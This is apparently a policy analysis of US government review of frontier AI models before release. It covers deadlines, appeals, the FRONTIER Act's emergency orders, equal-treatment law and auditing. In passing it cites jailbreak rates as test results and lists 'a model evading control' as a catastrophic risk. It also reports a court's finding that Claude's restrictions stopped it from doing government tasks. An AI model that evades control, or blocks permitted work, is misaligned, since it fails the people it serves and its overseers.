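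Tips from competitors need particular care, because a competitor can be right about a danger and still have a commercial reason to report it. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) reports that Amazon's concerns about Anthropic's safety went to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. If a tip concerns a jailbreak, testers could try the same technique on every model above the threshold and act on all the results. This would take up testers' time, but officials would learn whether the problem is limited to one company.

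### Deadlines, conditions and appeals

The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the June order does not specify what happens if the 30 days end before officials finish, or if they and the developer disagree about a fix. The developer could in theory release the model anyway, but it would have to worry about the government's reaction. Officials could therefore delay a company they disliked by doing nothing.

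A fixed deadline with a default outcome would prevent this. If officials had not objected in writing by day 30, the developer could release the model. For an open-weight model, which nobody can recall after release, the rule might allow one 15-day extension with a written reason. The risk is that a dangerous model could reach the public because testers ran out of time. That could easily happen, since the Brennan Center reports that CISA, one of the agencies that designed the testing process, has lost a third of its staff. The 30 days should start only when the developer provides working access, or a developer could use them up by withholding it. Officials should record every pause in the count, because pausing it would be the easiest way around the deadline.

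Conditions for release give officials more room for favouritism than the deadline does. The Center for American Progress worries that the administration could secretly demand changes to a model's political content in exchange for release. A rule could limit conditions to the danger that led to the review, and require officials to state which test result led to each condition and which result would lift it. If officials tell a company to cut successful jailbreaks from 20% to 5% on a particular test, a rival's results on that test can show whether officials held both companies to the same standard. Nobody can make that comparison if officials only tell the company to improve its safeguards.

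Such limits reduce officials' flexibility. A tester might discover an unexpected danger that no permitted condition addresses, so the government would still need an emergency power. Written reasons also take staff time, and officials may paste the same paragraph into every decision, although requiring figures makes that harder.

If a developer disputes a result, a separate team could repeat the test, and a panel outside the reviewing agency could decide the appeal within ten days. Both steps would give more people access to an unreleased model, which increases the risk of a leak. Appeals also favour companies with large legal departments. A free appeal based on the test records and a short written statement would suit a 50-person laboratory better than a hearing. Even then, some small developers would not appeal for fear of annoying the people who will review their next model.

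Outsiders can also influence a decision. David Sacks stepped down as the White House's AI chief in March, but according to media reports cited by the Brennan Center, he was instrumental in persuading Trump to hold off on the order in May. Some developers have given large sums to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions. Officials could log everyone outside the testing team who contacts them about a pending review, as American law already requires for private contacts in some formal agency hearings. The log might make people speak less frankly, but it would let auditors see who had intervened.

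### Choosing trusted partners

The June order sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners and no end date for their early access. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* cites the law firm A&O Shearman, which advised companies to approach agencies "proactively" to improve their chances of selection. A company with no lawyers in Washington is unlikely to get this advice or be able to act on it. The Center for American Progress imagines a more serious abuse, in which officials secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee.

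Officials could publish the conditions for becoming a partner. An applicant might have to run critical infrastructure or maintain widely used software, show that it can protect its access, and agree to use the model only for defence. Every partner's head start would end on the same date. Adding partners would increase the risk of a leak, and checking applications would take time that defenders could spend fixing flaws. A public list of partners would show attackers where to look for the model, so officials could give the names only to Congress.

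### How much secrecy security requires

The argument for secrecy is strongest for test questions, unrepaired flaws and intelligence about attackers. If officials announced that they had delayed a model because it could break into a particular brand of hospital software, they would direct criminals to that software, so they have good reason to keep the explanation secret until hospitals have installed a fix. But attackers would learn almost nothing from hearing that a review lasted 41 days and ended with two conditions about safeguards.

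Once a model is released, officials could publish how long its review took, the outcome, and the general type of reason for it. The developer would get its own full results. Congressional committees and auditors with security clearances would get everything, including how rival models scored. Reasons could be kept secret for only 90 days unless officials explained in writing why secrecy was still necessary. Small developers would probably gain most, because they have the least contact with testers.

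Disclosure to Congress also has risks, because members or their staff may leak information and some will lobby for companies in their own states. The Center for American Progress goes further and suggests that Congress might be able to override a restriction on a model. That could stop a serious abuse, but it is riskier than only informing Congress, because a vote on one company's product would attract the political pressure that the rule is supposed to keep out.

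### Whether a review power invites political pressure

Some critics think these safeguards would fail because politicians will want to use any power to hold back a model. Loesel (2026) makes this argument in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public AI services in 2023. Regulators then started withholding approval until models conformed to "core socialist values", which turned registration into licensing. Loesel fears that an American administration could similarly start by asking about cyber weapons and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel prefers the voluntary testing that CAISI was already doing.

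The comparison with China has limits, because American courts are a stronger check on the executive. But the incentive Loesel describes does not depend on the country. A company that can't earn anything from a finished model until officials approve it has a strong reason to accept demands it would otherwise refuse.

Supporters of a formal rule can reply that politics influenced decisions even without one. Loesel wrote in May, when voluntary testing was the government's main approach. Anthropic was taking part in that testing, but the Commerce Department still forced Fable 5 off the market a month later. Axios described the result as "case-by-case interventions without clear rules", in which companies had to deal with personalities and politics as well as policy. Officials who fear a cyberattack will use whatever power they have, and the export controls they used in June had no published standard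 or deadline for AI models.

This reply works only if the new power replaces the improvised ones. If Congress creates a review power and leaves the others in place, officials gain another way to pressure companies. The FRONTIER Act tries to replace other powers only for emergencies.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The House text defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or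 a model evading control.

The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. Before issuing it, the Secretary would have to notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explained in writing that there was no time. A final order would require a written finding with the facts and main reasons behind it. Each order would have to describe the restrictions, the conditions for lifting them, and any repair that would remove the danger.

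| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Developer asks for a hearing | Within 10 days of the provisional order |
| Secretary holds the hearing and decides | Within 30 days of the request |
| Provisional order ends | After 45 days, 7 days after the hearing decision, or when a final order replaces it, whichever comes first |
| Final order ends | After 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it |
| Secretary answers a request to lift an order | Within 14 days |
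| Secretary sends an order or renewal to Congress | Within 3 days |

The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. A final order could be renewed for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. The bill does not limit the number of renewals. Together, one provisional order and one final order could stop a model for 135 days.

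At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define "adequate", and the Secretary could appoint the hearing officer, so a developer might reasonably doubt that the hearing was independent. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, a technical assessment using them must accompany the finding. But Section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to publish any methods, so the Secretary could skip the assessment by publishing none.

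A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within ten days of the lawsuit. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it. The judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. This standard favors the government more than the one at the hearing, because the developer would have to show that the decision was unreasonable.

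Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order followed. If the Secretary let the provisional order expire, a developer could lose 45 days of sales and never get an ordinary court ruling on whether the order was justified. An order as long as Anthropic's 19-day shutdown in June would have ended before any such review. The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. It is unclear whether a company could use this exception to argue that the Secretary had used a valid law to punish it for criticism.

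Final orders would be public, with explanations for any redactions, but provisional orders would go only to four congressional committees. That is better than the June letter, which came with no duty to tell the public anything. But section 8 does not require the Secretary to compare a model with its rivals. Congress could add a sentence requiring each finding to list models with similar test results and explain why the order did not cover them. In a real emergency, the Secretary could add this comparison a week later.

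### What the exclusivity clause leaves open

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a developer's use or release of a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other such limit would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it. Rep. Obernolte's office says the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", and this clause does the most to keep officials from using improvised powers.

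The clause applies only when catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason for acting. Officials could still use export controls to keep a model from a foreign military, or cancel a contract because they disliked its terms. They could also cite a danger too small or too distant to meet the definition of catastrophic risk. The June letter to Anthropic mentioned national security without details. If the clause had been law, Anthropic could have sued, but it would first have had to prove the government's real reason.

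The clause would not protect models trained with 10²⁶ operations or less, because the bill does not count them as frontier models. The Secretary could not issue an emergency order against the 50-person laboratory in the earlier example, but other officials could still use any powers they had. In an emergency, a small developer might therefore lack the hearing and deadline that a large developer with an equally dangerous model would get.

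Informal requests are another gap. The clause covers "any action" that has the purpose or effect of limiting a model, which might include a phone call asking a company to delay its launch. But the remedy is to make the action unenforceable, which a request already is. A court ruling that the company was free to refuse would do little to help if it fears losing government contracts.

### What the law offers a company treated differently

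American agencies have to treat like cases alike. In *Westar Energy v. FERC* (2007), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that an agency that makes an exception in one case must do the same in similar cases or point to a relevant difference. Judges enforce this under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets them overturn arbitrary decisions. Mark and Scher argue that an AI regulator would likewise have to apply its criteria consistently and have a reasonable basis for failing a model. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), judges also assess an agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time, so government lawyers can't supply new ones later.

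This is probably the most useful claim for a company that a regulator has treated worse than its rival. But the company can generally challenge only an agency's final decision. A request to postpone a launch may not count as one, and courts don't treat the president as an agency. The company also needs evidence about its rival's model, which the government may have classified.

A "class of one" claim rests on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which binds federal officials through the Fifth Amendment. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of access across a homeowner's land before connecting her to the water supply, although it had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her case proceed, saying that a person can bring an equal protection claim as a class of one if officials intentionally treated her differently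 from others in a similar position without any rational basis.

AI companies would find such a claim hard to win, because the government can easily supply a rational basis for treating two models differently when they differ in dozens of ways. In *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to allow class-of-one claims by public employees because employment decisions depend on many subjective, individual judgements. The government would probably argue that national security reviews do too. A threshold with published criteria would weaken that argument, since it would leave fewer subjective judgements. Mark and Scher think lawsuits over limits on releasing models are unlikely to raise equal-protection problems.

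Export controls give a company even less protection. The Export Control Reform Act, at 50 U.S.C. § 4821, exempts actions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment and judicial review. A company that receives an "is informed" letter therefore can't bring the ordinary claim that the decision was arbitrary or inconsistent. It can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), an appeals court held that a similar bar in an earlier export law left both arguments available. Officials who want to avoid explaining why they treated two companies differently have a reason to choose export controls over a reviewable process.

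### Two rulings on Anthropic

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's supply-chain designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. The courts reached opposite results within a month. Neither court decided whether the June export-control letter was lawful.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim in August. She found that officials had retaliated against the company for protected speech, denied it a hearing before acting, and broken the procurement law they cited (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Their entire justification was a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it was supposed to support. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust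 the company, a claim it based partly on Anthropic's criticism in the press. Lin permanently barred the administration from enforcing the measures, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

The evidence of retaliation was unusually strong. Trump had publicly called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Pentagon officials kept negotiating with it after declaring it a risk. A more careful administration could leave much less evidence for a judge to find.

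Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government in the other case, accepts that invoking national security should not end judicial review.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit largely adopted the government's view. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. The majority held that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a fair chance to respond and had excluded the company over a contract term, not its views on regulation.

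The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that this requires bad intent. CCIA, a technology trade group that filed a brief on Anthropic's side, reports in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the court's majority disagreed and looked at what the company does, whatever its motive. Judge Karen Henderson objected in dissent that any contractor willing to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable would now be a risk. If the law covers every supplier that enforces its terms of use, officials can apply it selectively by choosing which of them to exclude.

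In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The court took 200 days to rule. Anthropic could survive the financial harm, but a start-up with six months of cash would have run out of money before the ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

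### Comparing decisions in pairs

Lawsuits are too slow and expensive to catch most selective treatment, and with only a few reviews a year, statistical tests can't catch it either. Suppose officials review eight models, four from companies that criticise the government and four from companies that support it. They delay three of the critics' models and one of the supporters'. If officials had picked the four delayed models at random, a gap at least that large against the critics would appear 24% of the time.

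Auditors can learn more by examining two similar cases closely:

1. Before looking at the decisions, they choose two models with similar scores on the same version of the test, reviewed within a few months of each other.
2. They list the differences that affect risk, such as the strength of safeguards, the form of release and what attackers could already get elsewhere.
3. They collect the reasons that officials recorded at the time and ignore any they added later.
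4. They apply each reason to the other model and ask whether it would have led to the same decision.
5. They record how much of the difference the reasons explain, and ask officials about the rest.

In this hypothetical example, Company A's chief executive has criticised the administration and Company B's has praised it. The review threshold is 50, and the test has a margin of error of 3 points.

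| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber score | 61 | 60 |
| Form of release | Closed | Closed |
| Successful jailbreak attempts | 12% | 14% |
| Time to detect simulated misuse | 6 days | 1 hour |
| Length of review | 50 days | 30 days |
| Recorded reasons for delay | Weak safeguards and slow detection of misuse | None |

The two models' scores are effectively equal. Weak safeguards can't explain Company A's longer review, because testers broke through Model B's safeguards slightly more often. Slow detection is a better explanation, since Company A would have taken days to notice an attacker that Company B would have caught within an hour. But Company A fixed this, and testers confirmed the fix on day 32, so the recorded reasons leave 18 of the 20 extra days unexplained.

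Those 18 days don't prove that officials were punishing Company A. The officials may have been short of staff, or a serious attack elsewhere may have made them more cautious. If so, they should have recorded the reason, and the same caution should appear in their other reviews that month. One unexplained gap justifies a question to the agency. If three or four gaps over several years all hurt the same company, Congress should investigate.

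If a small developer's model has no close match, auditors could remove the company's name from the file and ask a second team of officials what they would have decided. Auditors should also use public benchmarks to compare the models officials tested with similar models they did not test, because a favoured company's model may never have entered review.

The auditors need access to classified results and independence from the agencies involved. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would be a reasonable choice. The FRONTIER Act already calls for a yearly report from the office on whether private verification organisations are independent of the AI industry, and Congress could add a report on whether officials treat similar models alike. The office could publish its conclusions about each pair of similar models without revealing test questions or unfixed flaws.

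An official can still write a plausible reason for a decision made on other grounds. Comparing decisions across companies makes this harder to sustain, because officials would have to apply the same reason to the next company, even one they want to help. But the comparison comes too late to restore a lost launch date. A rule could partly compensate a developer for an unexplained delay by refunding its fees and putting it first in the queue for its next review.
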